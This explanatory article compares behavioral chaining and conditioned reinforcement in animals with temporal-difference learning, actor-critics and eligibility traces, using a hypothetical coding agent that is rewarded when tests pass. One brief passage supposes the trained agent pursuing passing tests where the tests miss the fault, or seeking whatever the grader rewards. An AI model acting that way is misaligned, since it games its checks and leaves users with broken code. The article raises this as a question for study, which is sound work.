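# Behavioral Chaining, Conditioned Reinforcement and How Reinforcement Learning Agents Build Goal-Directed Sequences

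## Behavior chains, conditioned reinforcers and the credit assignment problem

Behavioral chaining is the learning of a sequence of actions in which only the last action produces a reward. Psychologists have studied such sequences since the 1890s, when Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food in view outside. To open one of the boxes, a cat had to press a platform, claw at a string and push a bar. Delayed reward is also a difficulty in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A program may take hundreds of actions before it receives any reward, and its training method has to determine which of those actions to make more likely.

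A rat in a test chamber pulls a cord, and a light comes on. Pressing a lever delivers a food pellet only while the light is on. Food never directly follows the cord-pull, but a trained rat routinely pulls the cord.

Now take a coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files and run commands on a computer. It receives a bug report, finds the file with the fault, edits the file and runs the project's tests. If the tests pass, the training program records a reward of 1. Finding the file earns nothing, and neither does editing it. Laid out link by link, the two sequences look much alike:

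| Learner | Situation | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rat | Light off, cord within reach | Pull the cord | Light comes on |
| Rat | Light on | Press the lever | Food |
| Coding agent | Bug report | Find the file | File contents appear |
| Coding agent | File contents | Edit the file | Changed file |
| Coding agent | Changed file | Run the tests | Tests pass, reward of 1 |

### What the light does

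Food is a *primary reinforcer*, meaning that it strengthens behavior without prior learning. For the coding agent, the trainer's reward plays roughly this role. But a rat tastes its food, and won't work hard for more if it has just eaten. The coding agent usually never encounters its reward, which is a number the training program uses after the run to adjust the model.

A *conditioned reinforcer*, called a secondary reinforcer in older texts, is a stimulus that comes to strengthen behavior because a reinforcer has followed that stimulus. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda, 2016) gives the example of a dog that repeatedly hears a click before it gets food. The dog eventually learns to do things that produce only the click.

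A *discriminative stimulus* is a stimulus that prompts a response because that response is reinforced in its presence. The light in the rat's chamber is an example, since the lever works only while the light is on. A *behavior chain* is a sequence in which each response produces the stimulus for the next, and the last response produces the primary reinforcer.

The light can have both functions because it comes between two responses, as the result of pulling the cord and the condition for pressing the lever. The same experience can establish both. Each time the rat presses the lever in the light and eats, the light has come shortly before food, which is how a conditioned reinforcer forms. Pressing has also produced food while the light was on, which is how a discriminative stimulus forms. The light can then reinforce the cord-pull that produced it and prompt the lever press that should follow.

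A stimulus can also serve one of these functions without the other. A click that precedes free food may be rewarding to a dog without prompting any particular trick. In the coding agent's run, the open file has the same position in the sequence as the light, since it results from the search and sets up the edit. But that position doesn't show whether the file's appearance strengthens the search, as the click strengthens the dog's behavior.

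### Testing whether a stimulus reinforces

*Conditioned Reinforcement* (Bell and McDevitt, 2014) gives the traditional criterion that a stimulus is a conditioned reinforcer if presenting it immediately after a response makes that response more likely in future. This criterion is hard to apply within a chain. If the rat pulls the cord more often, the light may have strengthened the pulling, but so may the food that came a few seconds later. Experimenters therefore remove the food and test whether the stimulus alone can teach the animal something new.

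*Cues Paired with either Rapid or Slower Self-Administered Cocaine Injections* (2011) includes a simple example of the procedure, with water as the reward. Once a day for ten days, thirsty rats received small amounts of water together with a light and a tone, while the levers stayed retracted. The experimenters then introduced two levers for the first time. Pressing one produced five seconds of the light and tone, on average after every second press, and pressing the other produced nothing. The rats received no water during the 40-minute session. Because neither lever had ever produced water, earlier rewarded pressing could not explain a preference between them.

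The new response can also be a nose poke. In *Environmental enrichment promotes adaptive responding during tests of behavioral regulation* (2024), the stimulus was an illuminated lever, which rats saw for eight seconds before each food pellet, 25 times a day for five days. For the test, the experimenters replaced the food cup with the lever and gave the rats two ports to poke with their snouts, only one of which was active.

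*Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017) compared two levers that each produced a two-second cue. One cue had been paired with reward in training and the other had not, and rats pressed more for the paired cue. This is a stricter test than using a lever that does nothing as the control, because rats may press for any light or sound that breaks the monotony.

The same rats could also press for a "preconditioned" cue, which the experimenters had paired with the rewarded cue before pairing the rewarded cue with food. They pressed little for it, and no more than for a comparison cue, so an indirect link to food was not enough to make the cue reinforcing in this experiment. This result is relevant to behavior chains because the classic explanation is that each stimulus becomes reinforcing through its link to a later stimulus that already reinforces.

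A positive result in the new-response test shows that a stimulus *can* strengthen an action even when no food follows. But food still comes at the end of an ordinary chain, so the test doesn't show how much of the cord-pulling there is due to the light.

### States, values and credit

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for this situation. The *state* is everything about the learner's current situation that affects what happens next. For the rat, this is whether the light is on or off, and for the coding agent, it is the bug report and everything the agent has read and changed so far. An *action* is what the learner does in that state. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the coding agent's policy is the language model itself. *Reward* is the number the learner receives after an action, and it is usually zero.

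The *return* is the total reward from some point until the end of the run. Many methods discount rewards that arrive later, so that the return is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives with the coding agent's third action counts as 0.81 at the start of the run.

*Value* is the return that the learner can expect from a state, as distinct from the reward it receives there. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the coding agent always finds the right file but repairs the fault in only half of its attempts. With the file open, the agent has received no reward, but the value of its state is 0.5. A correct edit raises the value to 1 and a botched one lowers it to 0, in both cases before the tests run. Anyone with a good estimate of these values could therefore judge the edit immediately.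 A learned estimate used this way is called a *critic*.

Without such an estimate, the learner has only the final result to learn from. If the coding agent opens four wrong files, finds the right one, makes a pointless change, fixes the bug and passes the tests, it gets the same reward of 1 as it would for a run with no wasted steps. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out which earlier actions to strengthen or weaken after the outcome.

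Enquist and colleagues consider a chain of arbitrary length in which one action in each state leads onward and every other action sends the animal back to the beginning. They first apply a standard learning rule that values an action only by the primary reinforcement in the state it leads to. This rule can learn the last step, but every state before the reward takes a little time and effort, so the rule ends up giving correct earlier actions, such as pulling a cord, exactly the same negative value as mistakes, such as scratching at the wall.

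Sharing credit equally also causes problems. In the late 1950s, the computer scientist Richard Friedberg had a machine generate random programs of 64 instructions and, whenever one worked, strengthen the individual instructions in it. The machine solved some extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, attributed the failure to credit assignment. He argued that instructions work in groups, so crediting each one separately misses what made the program succeed.

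### How the idea reached AI

In the 1930s and 1940s, the psychologists B. F. Skinner and Clark Hull developed the main ideas about how animals learn behavior chains and learn from delayed reward. Skinner introduced the term chaining for linking single behaviors, or short sequences, into longer ones. Hull wanted to explain how animals learn when reward comes late, and he proposed two mechanisms. The first is an internal trace that an action leaves behind, which allows a reward to strengthen the action if it arrives before the trace fades. Hull estimated from the data that the trace disappears within 30 to 40 seconds. For longer delays, he proposed that secondary reinforcement passes backward from the goal. Experiments gave him some support, because delay harmed learning less when the same stimuli regularly filled the waiting time.

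The first learning program built on a comparable principle seems not to have drawn on psychology. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which he described in 1959, scored a position by adding up weighted features such as mobility and control of the center. It then searched several moves ahead, used the results to score the position again, and corrected the weights using the difference between the two scores. The program could therefore learn at every move, rather than only once per game from a win or loss.

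Minsky connected conditioned reinforcement to the credit assignment problem, which he named in 1961. He asked how to divide the credit for a won game of chess among perhaps a million internal decisions, and thought equal shares would work only if the decisions hardly depended on one another. He also sketched a machine with an extra unit that would learn which signals tended to precede reward and then issue reinforcement when those signals appeared. If the signals could pass their reinforcing power to earlier ones, the machine might handle whole chains of subproblems.

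Minsky worried that the loop could feed on itself and that the machine's values might then drift away from anything useful. He also noted that chaining effects of this kind were very hard to demonstrate in lower animals.

Little followed for more than a decade, until Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson built a program in the early 1980s that learned to keep a hinged pole upright by pushing a cart back and forth. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart ran out of track. One component, the critic, learned to predict failure, and changes in that prediction served as immediate reinforcement for the component that chose the pushes.

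*A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (Sutton and Barto, 1987) brought the method back to animal learning, using a minor variant of Sutton's algorithm for credit assignment over time to model experiments in which one stimulus predicts another. While the leading model of the day, by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, changed its associations once per trial, Sutton and Barto's changed them from moment to moment. A light that already predicted food could therefore produce learning as soon as it came on. Their simulations included second-order conditioning, in which an animal learns about a stimulus that is followed only by another learned signal.

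By then, according to Enquist and colleagues, psychologists had largely lost interest in conditioned reinforcement as behaviorism declined. Theorists who developed mathematical models of animal learning in the 1970s and 1980s left it out, and those models remain central to the field. Animal trainers and reinforcement learning researchers kept using the idea.

In the 1990s, the robotics researchers David Touretzky and Lisa Saksida tried to combine those two traditions in "Skinnerbots". They observed that animals learned far more complicated behavior through conditioning than robots did through the reinforcement learning of the time, so they included conditioned reinforcers and explicit action sequences in their model. In simulation, the model learned a memory task in stages, much as rats and monkeys do, and they later used it to train a mobile robot.

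### Where the views part

The oldest disagreement is over what the light does. In the classic explanation, it strengthens the cord-pull, so the animal learns the chain backward from the food. Bell and McDevitt describe three alternatives or supplements, called marking, bridging and timing. All three treat the stimulus as a signal of how far off the primary reinforcer is, and such a signal could help an animal find its way to food without reinforcing any behavior.

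It is unclear whether training artificial agents requires any counterpart of the light. *Temporal-difference learning* has an obvious candidate in its value estimates. It moves each state's estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state, so a step into a better state can raise the previous state's estimate before any reward comes. A *policy gradient* method, which directly raises the probability of actions followed by better-than-average outcomes, can work without such a counterpart. When the coding agent's tests pass, the method can strengthen everything the agent did in that run, including the steps spent on the four wrong files, and rely on many further runs to make the useless steps less likely.

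If value spreads backward from the reward, the agent should learn the end of the task before the beginning, whereas if every step receives the same credit, being close to the reward doesn't help a step get learned sooner. Either way, the agent must first complete the whole task by chance, unless a trainer teaches the last step first or builds the sequence up from the first step.

After training, the coding agent may pursue passing tests even where the tests miss the fault. Passing tests would then be a *proxy goal*, something an agent pursues because it went with reward in training and not because the trainer wanted it. Or the agent may be *reward-seeking*, choosing its behavior according to what it believes the grader rewards. Experimenters study a related question in rats with a *devaluation test*, in which they make the food worthless after training and see whether the animal, without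 feedback, still works for it. The coding agent's training record doesn't show which possibility is true, because a passed test earned the same reward of 1 in every case.

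## The view that sequences are built backward from the reward

The classic explanation requires the food's power to strengthen behavior to pass back from each stimulus to the one before it. Stated only in words, this is easy to doubt, because the power might fade after a link or two or, as Minsky feared, reinforce itself. Enquist and colleagues state the idea in two short equations and show that an animal learning by them should, with enough experience, end up behaving close to optimally. The equations are a form of the temporal-difference (TD) learning that Sutton and Barto developed, so the mathematical case for chaining in animals is largely the case for TD learning in machines.

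### From one response to several

The argument starts with a bird that has found a fruit. The bird can peck, fly, sit or preen, and only pecking leads to sweet juice. After each attempt, the bird adjusts its estimate of what the response is worth:

Δv(S→B) = α₁ [u(S′) − v(S→B)]

Here S is the bird's current state, B is its response, and S′ is the next state. The estimated value of making response B in state S is v(S→B), and Δv is the change in that estimate. The primary reinforcement in the new state is u(S′), which evolution has fixed as positive for food, negative for injury, and slightly negative for states in which nothing happens. The learning rate α₁ is the fraction of the gap between estimate and outcome that the bird closes each time, so at 0.5 it closes half. The equation is Rescorla and Wagner's rule applied to responses instead of signals.

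In the model, the bird chooses among responses using a formula known as softmax, which makes the probability of each response proportional to e^(βv). The bird chooses at random when β is 0, and almost always makes the response with the highest estimate when β is very large. If pecking is worth 1 more than preening and β is 2, the bird pecks about seven times as often as it preens. Some randomness is necessary because a bird that never tried the other responses couldn't compare them.

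This rule can learn only the last step of a sequence. If a trainer used it on the coding agent, with the small penalties set to zero, the estimate for running the tests on a repaired file would rise from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875. The estimate for opening the right file would stay at 0 even after a thousand successful runs.

Chaining adds a second quantity, w(S), which is the conditioned reinforcement value of a state:

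Δv(S→B) = α₁ [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α₂ [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

The first equation now updates the value of a response using the whole value, learned and innate, of the state it leads to. The second moves the conditioned value of the current state toward the whole value of the next state, at its own learning rate, α₂. Both equations use only what the animal has just experienced: the state it was in, its response, and the state that followed.

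The two estimates change at different times. If a rat sometimes presses the lever in the light and sometimes grooms, only the response it makes gets a new v, while the light gets a new w either way. The light's value therefore depends on what the rat does when the light is on. If the rat has not yet learned to press the lever in the light, the light has little value, even if pressing would deliver food every time.

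Both brackets subtract the current estimate, which partly addresses Minsky's worry about a self-reinforcing loop. Once a state's value matches what follows it, learning stops. In a task that ends with a single reward of 1, estimates that start at 0 never rise above 1.

### A chain of three states

The coding agent's task has three states before the reward: the bug report, the open file and the edited file. Suppose that all values start at 0, both learning rates are 0.5, waiting costs nothing, and the agent happens to take only correct actions. Passing the tests at the end brings a reward of 1. The conditioned values of the three states then develop as follows:

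| After run | Bug report | File open | File edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first run, the steps from the bug report to the open file and from the open file to the edited file both lead from one state with no value to another. Only the last step brings a reward, which moves the edited file's value halfway from 0 to 1.

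In the second run, the edit leads to a state already worth 0.5, so the open file's value moves halfway there, to 0.25, before the agent reaches the reward. The edited file's value then moves halfway from 0.5 to 1, reaching 0.75. In the third run, finding the file leads to a state worth 0.25, so the bug report gains its first value, 0.125.

The edited file reaches a value of 0.5 in the first run, the open file in the third, and the bug report in the fifth. In this example, the response values equal the state values because the agent makes only one response in each state and the two learning rates are equal.

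The example assumes that the agent has already found the correct sequence, which takes longer and longer by chance as the sequence grows.

### Why the learned values come out right

The second chaining equation is TD learning in different notation, with u(S′) as the reward, w(S) as the estimated value of a state, and no discounting.

To show that this leads somewhere useful, Enquist and colleagues compare the learned values with the true ones. Let w\*(S) be the total primary reinforcement that an animal can expect after state S, given how it behaves. That total consists of what the next state brings plus everything after it, so the true values have to satisfy

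w\*(S) = Σ P(S,S′) [u(S′) + w\*(S′)]

where P(S,S′) is the probability that S′ follows S, and the sum runs over all the states that might come next. This is a *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For the coding agent that repairs the fault in half of its attempts, it gives the open file a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.5.

*Dynamic programming* is a set of techniques that use such equations to find the best course of action by working out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Biologists use it to calculate how an animal should forage, and then compare the result with what the animal does. They don't think the animal does the calculation itself, since it would have to know every probability and reward in advance.

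Chaining gets close to the same result without that knowledge. Averaged over many visits to a state, the change in w(S) is proportional to the gap between w(S) and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the learned w(S′) in place of the true value. Each visit is a small, noisy step toward what dynamic programming would compute. The animal doesn't need to know the probabilities, because likely states follow more often and so affect the average more.

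The result holds only if the learning rates are small enough for chance outcomes to average out, the animal keeps exploring, and it can tell the states apart. Within those limits, chaining can even teach an animal to give up an immediate reward. Enquist and colleagues simulated an animal that could take a reward worth 1 or wait for one worth 5, with a penalty of 0.2 for each state without a reward. At first the animal's tendency to wait barely increased, because the state that followed waiting had no learned value yet. After the animal had waited and taken the larger reward a few times by chance, that state gained conditioned value, and reaching it began to reinforce waiting.

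### The TD error and the actor-critic

Reinforcement learning researchers have a name for the bracket in the second equation. The *TD error* is the difference between what a state turned out to be worth, judged one step later, and the earlier estimate:

δ = R + γV(S′) − V(S)

R is the reward on this step, V is the estimated value, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the values of the three states in the coding agent's chain would settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 instead of all approaching 1. Enquist and his coauthors' model has no γ, but its small penalty for every unrewarded state similarly makes a longer route to the same food worth less.

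The errors in the undiscounted example show where the reinforcement occurs. In the first run, they are 0, 0 and 1 for the three steps. In the second run, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and in the third, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The reward always arrives at the end, but more of the learning happens earlier with each run. Once the values have settled, all three errors are 0, and an expected reward produces no further learning. Some neuroscientists think dopamine cells in the brain carry this kind of signal.

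In this equation, a rise in value has the same effect as a reward of the same size, so it can serve as TD learning's counterpart of conditioned reinforcement.

An *actor-critic* system pairs a critic with an *actor*, the component that holds the policy. After every action, the critic's TD error is used to update both the critic's estimate and the actor. A positive error makes the actor more likely to take that action in that state, and a negative error makes it less likely. The pole-balancing program of Sutton, Barto and Anderson worked this way.

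For the coding agent that repairs the fault half the time, a correct edit gives an error of +0.5 and a botched edit gives an error of −0.5, so the actor becomes more likely to make the correct edit. When the tests then pass, the error is 0, because the critic had already predicted it. Finding the file also gives an error of 0, since the agent always finds it. So an actor-critic reinforces only the steps that turn out better than expected, not every step into a valuable state.

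### Letting credit reach back several steps

Moving value back one state per run is slow. In the example, the agent needed three successful runs before the bug report gained any value, and a chain of 50 states would need 50. *Eligibility traces*, a short-term record of which states the learner has visited, speed this up. They are much like the fading trace that Hull proposed in animals.

On each step, the learning program multiplies every state's trace by γλ and then adds 1 to the current state's trace. The trace parameter λ (lambda), which is between 0 and 1, sets how quickly traces fade. When a TD error occurs, the program changes every state's value by the learning rate times the error times that state's trace.

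In the first run of the coding agent's chain, the only error is the 1 at the end. By then, without discounting, the trace is 1 for the edited file, λ for the open file and λ² for the bug report. The values after that single run depend on λ:

| λ | Bug report | File open | File edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ at 0, only the current state's value is updated, as in the one-step TD learning in the earlier table. With λ at 0.5, the bug report gains as much value in one run as it previously gained in three. With λ at 1, every state's value moves halfway toward the final outcome, as if the program had waited until the end of the run and updated each state from the full return, which is called a *Monte Carlo* method. According to a set of study notes, *Eligibility traces* (wuciawe, 2019), intermediate settings often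 work better than either extreme.

Waiting for the true outcome doesn't always give the best estimate. Suppose the coding agent has opened a certain file in eight runs and passed the tests in six of them. It found the file with its usual search in seven runs and with a new search command in the other, which failed. Averaging full outcomes gives the new command a value of 0. One-step TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same eight runs, gives it the value of having that file open, which is 0.75. If the way the agent found the file makes no difference to the repair, 0.75 is the better estimate, because the bad edit had nothing to do with the search. But if the new command showed the agent only part of the file, the full outcome is the better guide.

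Traces also affect what counts as evidence of backward learning. With λ at 1 and only correct actions, the values of all three states rise together, to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. The backward order therefore comes from learning each state's value from the next one's, not from delayed reward alone. A learner with long traces could use TD errors throughout and still show hardly any backward order.

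### A-learning and its rivals

Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, developed the chaining equations into a broader theory of how animals learn. In this theory, when an animal perceives several stimuli at once, their values add up, and the same error updates each value. If a light already predicts the food, little error remains, so a newly added tone gains little value.

A-learning also covers classical conditioning, in which food follows a signal whatever the animal does. On their own, the equations would then reinforce every response equally. The model avoids this with built-in biases, such as a learning rate of zero for responses that the species doesn't readily connect with food. These biases are biologically plausible, but they give the theory many adjustable parts, which makes a successful simulation less impressive.

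In machine learning, the equations have the name QV-learning and are not widely used. The better-known methods differ mainly in how they fill in the value of the next state:

| Method | How a response gets credit for what comes later |
| --- | --- |
| A-learning | From a separately learned value of the next state |
| Q-learning | From the best response the learner knows in the next state |
| SARSA | From the response the learner actually makes in the next state |
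| Expected SARSA | From the average over responses in the next state, weighted by how likely each is |
| Actor-critic | From the TD error in a separately learned state value |

All of these can pass value backward along an ordinary chain. Ghirlanda and colleagues looked for situations in which these behave differently, and one was a familiar puzzle about persistence. A rat that has received food for only some of its lever presses keeps pressing for longer after the food stops than a rat that received food for every press, even though pressing was worth less to the more persistent rat.

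A-learning explains it through what the rat perceives after a failed press, such as the sound of the lever without the sound of the feeder. If every second press brought food, a failed press regularly came shortly before a successful one, so this sound acquired conditioned value. When the food stops altogether, each press still produces the sound, which keeps reinforcing pressing until it loses its value. For the rat that always got food, the sound is new and has no conditioned value at first.

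In the simulations, A-learning reproduced the greater persistence, but SARSA, Expected SARSA and the actor-critic did not. The actor-critic failed because only corrections to its state values affect its responses, although it learns those values in the same way as A-learning. With Q-learning, the partly rewarded response never died out without discounting, but setting γ to 0.6 fixed this. These results provide only modest support for A-learning, because they cover a single phenomenon and the Q-learning result shows how much the outcome can depend on one parameter.

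The predictions of A-learning and the actor-critic differ more clearly when a second lever is added. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever for food, and the experimenter then makes another lever deliver the same food. In A-learning, the rat compares the food with its low estimate for pressing the new lever, finds a large gap, and comes to use both levers equally. In the actor-critic, the rat compares the food with the value of the whole situation, which is already high, so the gap is small and the rat learns almost nothing about the new lever.

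Ghirlanda and colleagues consider equal use more realistic, because animals tend to distribute their responses in proportion to the reinforcement each brings. They report simulations of the two-lever case but no experiment with rats. By the same reasoning, a coding agent trained with a critic would gain little from finding a second way to fix a bug if it already had a reliable one that was just as good. This is so far only an inference from the equations.

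### What chaining predicts about the order of learning

The most direct prediction is that late steps are learned first. Ghirlanda and colleagues found this order when they simulated a chain of two responses, and Enquist and colleagues found a similar order in a longer simulation based on how wild chimpanzees in Guinea crack nuts. The chimpanzees pick up a nut, place it on a flat stone, pick up a second stone, strike the nut, and eat it. The simulated animal began with about a 2.5% chance of choosing the right behavior at each step and became proficient after about 1,500 attempts.

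States closer to eating gained value before more distant ones. Most states first lost value, because holding a nut is worth nothing to an animal that can't open it. The open nut could gain value earlier because the simulation occasionally gave the animal one without any work, as happens when young chimpanzees steal open nuts from their mothers.

Complete sequences then appeared quite suddenly, over about 100 attempts, although the values had been growing all along. A complete sequence requires every step, so an observer who counted only cracked nuts would have seen almost nothing and then rapid success. Similarly, a sudden jump in the number of tests a coding agent passes is compatible with slow backward learning but doesn't demonstrate it.

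Outside the laboratory, young black rats learn to strip pine cones in a similar order. They eat seeds first, then work on cones that their mothers have partly opened, and finally strip whole cones. This fits chaining, but the mothers' leftovers may determine the order as much as the learning rule does.

So far, we have only inferred from the equations that the coding agent would master editing before searching. This inference assumes short traces and equally hard steps. A language model may already know how to search for a file before its reward training starts, in which case the order in which it masters these steps would be little evidence of how value spreads.

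### Whether early steps are the most fragile

Early steps are the last to gain value, so they are the weakest part of the chain if training stops too soon. With discounting, they also remain the least valuable. With γ at 0.9, the first state of a 20-state chain is worth only about 0.14 when the final reward is 1. An immediate reward of 0.2 for doing something else would therefore draw the learner off the chain at the start but not near the end. An early step also can't be worth much if the learner usually fails at any later step.

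When the final reward disappears, however, the early steps are the last to lose value. Suppose that all three values in the coding agent's chain have reached 1, and passing the tests then stops earning a reward. With the same learning rate, the values become (1, 1, 0.5) after one run, (1, 0.75, 0.25) after two and (0.875, 0.5, 0.125) after three. The bug report, the first step in the chain, keeps its full value for two runs after the reward stops. The decreases spread back along the chain at the same pace as the earlier increases did.

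Experiments in which researchers made food unattractive support this pattern. As Ghirlanda and colleagues recount, Holland and Straub found in 1979 that behavior close to eating, such as picking up the pellet, was more sensitive to the change than earlier behavior, such as approaching the food cup. In 2005, Balleine and Dickinson found that the second response in a chain of two was more sensitive than the first.

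The same reasoning may explain why two similar studies from one laboratory disagreed. In one, the experimenters paired food pellets with a toxin once, and rats later pressed the lever as much as before in a test without food. In the other, they used three pairings, and the rats pressed less. In A-learning, one pairing lowers the value of the pellet's taste, and further pairings can lower the value of what comes before the taste, perhaps including stimuli also present in the test.

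This explanation depends on such shared stimuli, because A-learning stores only how good the next state is, not which food the lever produces. A rat that learns this way can't reason that pressing will bring something it no longer wants, so its first press in the test should be unaffected and the decline should begin with the second.

Published results rarely settle the matter, because researchers usually report many presses together. Two studies that counted presses minute by minute found a pattern like the simulated one, but a minute is long enough for a rat to press many times. An older experiment by Chen and Amsel is harder to explain. They made rats averse to a food in their home cages, and the rats then ran more slowly toward the place in a runway where they used to find it, even though the cage and the runway had few obvious stimuli in common.

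### Progress as a reinforcer

Chaining also predicts that progress through a sequence reinforces behavior, even when no reward follows. Skinner reported an effect of this kind in 1934. Rats learned to press a lever, which made the food dispenser produce a sound, and then to approach the dispenser and eat. After Skinner extinguished the pressing by disconnecting the lever, the sound still brought the rats to the dispenser. Pressing also recovered for a while when it produced the sound without food.

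Skinner concluded that only the links an animal performs without reward become weaker. This agrees with the chaining equations, which change a response's value only when the animal makes that response. Later experiments by Thrailkill and Bouton seemed to contradict him, because extinguishing one link in a sequence also weakened the other. Ghirlanda and colleagues point out that the rats could reach both the chain they pulled and the lever they pressed during extinction, so they sometimes made the other response too, without reward. When the experimenters left only the chain or only the lever in the chamber, extinguishing one link did not weaken the other.

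P. B. Cronin's 1980 experiment with pigeons is stronger evidence, because chaining correctly predicts a mistake the birds made. The pigeons could peck a red light, which led to food a minute later, or a green light, which led to no food. For one group, a white light stayed on for the minute after either choice, and the birds pecked red and green equally often. For another group, a yellow light followed red and a blue light followed green. These birds chose red about 95% of the time.

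For a third group, Cronin showed both colors after each choice, in opposite orders. Pecking red produced yellow, then blue, then food, while pecking green produced blue, then yellow, then no food. The pigeons chose green, the wrong light, about 90% of the time.

In the chaining model, blue gains value because food sometimes comes right after it, and never right after yellow. Pecking green produces blue at once, so blue reinforces the peck. Enquist and colleagues reproduced the error in a simulation by assuming that a pigeon can't distinguish the blue light just after its choice from the blue light just before food. The food can't explain the preference, since only pecking red led to it.

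Here an intermediate stimulus draws behavior away from the reward that gave the stimulus its value. For a coding agent, such a stimulus might be a sign of progress that looks the same in good and bad runs, such as a file that opens without errors. A critic that gave the sign the same value in both would reinforce actions that produced it too early. Cronin's results with pigeons make it only a reasonable guess that this happens in language models, and experiments would be needed to test it. This also differs from a trainer deliberately rewarding intermediate steps, because the misleading value is learned.

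Animal trainers have seen what looks like attachment to the intermediate stimulus itself. Keller and Marian Breland taught a raccoon to put a token into a box in exchange for food. The raccoon learned quickly at first, but then began to hold on to the token and gave it up only after much hesitation. In the model, the token has conditioned value because food follows it. That isn't enough to explain the hoarding, because depositing the token leads to food and so has a higher estimated value than keeping it.

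To reproduce the raccoon's behavior, Enquist and colleagues had to add an innate bias toward holding on to things associated with food. They set β to 3 for keeping the token and to 1 for everything else. The bias had no effect until the token had gained value, so the simulated raccoon, like the real one, learned the task before it began to hoard. A raccoon that learned only by chaining would have handed the token over.

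## Two objections from animal research: stimuli as signposts, and learning that looks back from the reward

In the chaining equations, the light gains value from the food and then strengthens the cord-pull that produced it. Some researchers agree that the rat learns what the light means but doubt that the light strengthens anything. They think the rat uses it as a signpost. Others doubt that value spreads back from one state to the one before it. They think an animal learns mainly when a reward arrives, by looking back at what came before it.

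### The light as a signpost

The signpost view rests partly on Davison and Baum's (2006) experiment with six pigeons, *Do Conditional Reinforcers Count?* The birds could work at either of two food sources. One source usually delivered food more often than the other, and the experimenters changed the odds after every ten food deliveries without signaling which source was now better. Food came with a light in the food tray, and sometimes the light came on alone.

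After food, the birds briefly favored the source that had just delivered it, which Davison and Baum call a preference pulse. The light alone produced a smaller pulse in the same direction, as a conditioned reinforcer should. But when the experimenters made the light come more often from the source that gave less food, the birds moved away from whichever source had just produced it. Brief flashes of a green key also attracted or repelled the birds, depending on whether the flashes were associated with more food or less. If the light simply strengthened the pecks before it, the birds should have returned to the same source in every case.

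In a follow-up with five pigeons, Davison and Baum (2007), in *Local Effects of Delayed Food*, extended the argument to food itself. They delayed the food by up to eight seconds after the peck. A longer delay weakened the preference pulse, as expected, but a longer delay at the *other* source strengthened it, even though nothing about the food just delivered had changed. They concluded that food, like learned stimuli, guides behavior. In a review, *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, Shahan (2010) finds the signpost account of learned stimuli plausible and considers its extension to food worth taking seriously.

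These results fit TD learning better than they fit the older idea that a stimulus strengthens whatever came before it. If the other source gets worse, the bird expects less food overall, so the same food produces a larger TD error. If the critic had learned that a light from the left means little food there, its value estimate would also drop when that light came on, and the drop would push the bird away.

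An animal's own behavior can also serve as a signpost. In *Divided control by past behavior, present stimuli, and future outcome value*, Gomes-Ng, Austin and colleagues (2026) let pigeons choose either two food deliveries after 8 seconds or six after 48 seconds. On trials where the colored lights gave conflicting information about which outcome was coming, the birds relied heavily on which key they had just pecked. Similarly, a rat might use its own pull of the cord as a cue to press the lever, and the light would then matter less than it appears to.

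### Bringing food closer

In a *concurrent-chains* experiment, a pigeon chooses between two chains. Pecking either of two white keys occasionally changes that key's color, and food follows some time later. Psychologists treat the choice between the white keys as a measure of how well each color reinforces pecking.

Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that a color reinforces pecking to the extent that it brings food closer. This is the *delay-reduction hypothesis*. If T is the average time to food while both keys are white, and t is the time to food once a color has appeared, the color's effect depends on T − t. For a red and a green key, the predicted share of pecks on the key that turns red is

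(T − t_red) / [(T − t_red) + (T − t_green)]

Suppose that red means food in 10 seconds, green means food in 30 seconds, and both colors come up equally often. The average time to food after a color appears is then 20 seconds, and the prediction depends on how long the keys stay white:

| Average time with white keys | T | Reduction with red | Reduction with green | Predicted share for red |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
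| 10 s | 30 s | 20 s | 0 s | 100% |
| 30 s | 50 s | 40 s | 20 s | 67% |
| 120 s | 140 s | 130 s | 110 s | 54% |

Red and green mean the same thing in every row, but the rows differ in how much each color improves on the situation before it.

The chaining model gives the same reductions as the delay-reduction hypothesis if each second without food carries a small penalty, c. In the middle row, the white keys are then worth 50c less than the food, red 10c less and green 30c less. The change to red therefore raises the value by 40c, and the change to green by 20c. These rises are TD errors, so the hypothesis is consistent with the idea that signals reinforce behavior, and conflicts only with the idea that a signal reinforces simply because food follows it.

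The hypothesis also implies that extra signals are worthless if they don't bring food any closer. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice*, a 2007 review of concurrent-chains experiments, supports this. Adding signals after a color had appeared didn't make birds prefer the chain with the extra signals. If anything, the birds preferred the other chain.

### Working for a signal

In chains, anything that changes how often the animal gets the signal usually also changes how often it gets food. L. B. Wyckoff separated the two in a 1951 thesis, which Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022) recount in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*. Pecking a white key produced food during some periods and nothing during others. A pigeon could step on a pedal to turn the key red in periods with food and green in periods without it, but stepping had no effect on the food.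 The pigeons readily learned to step on the pedal, which Wyckoff called an *observing response*.

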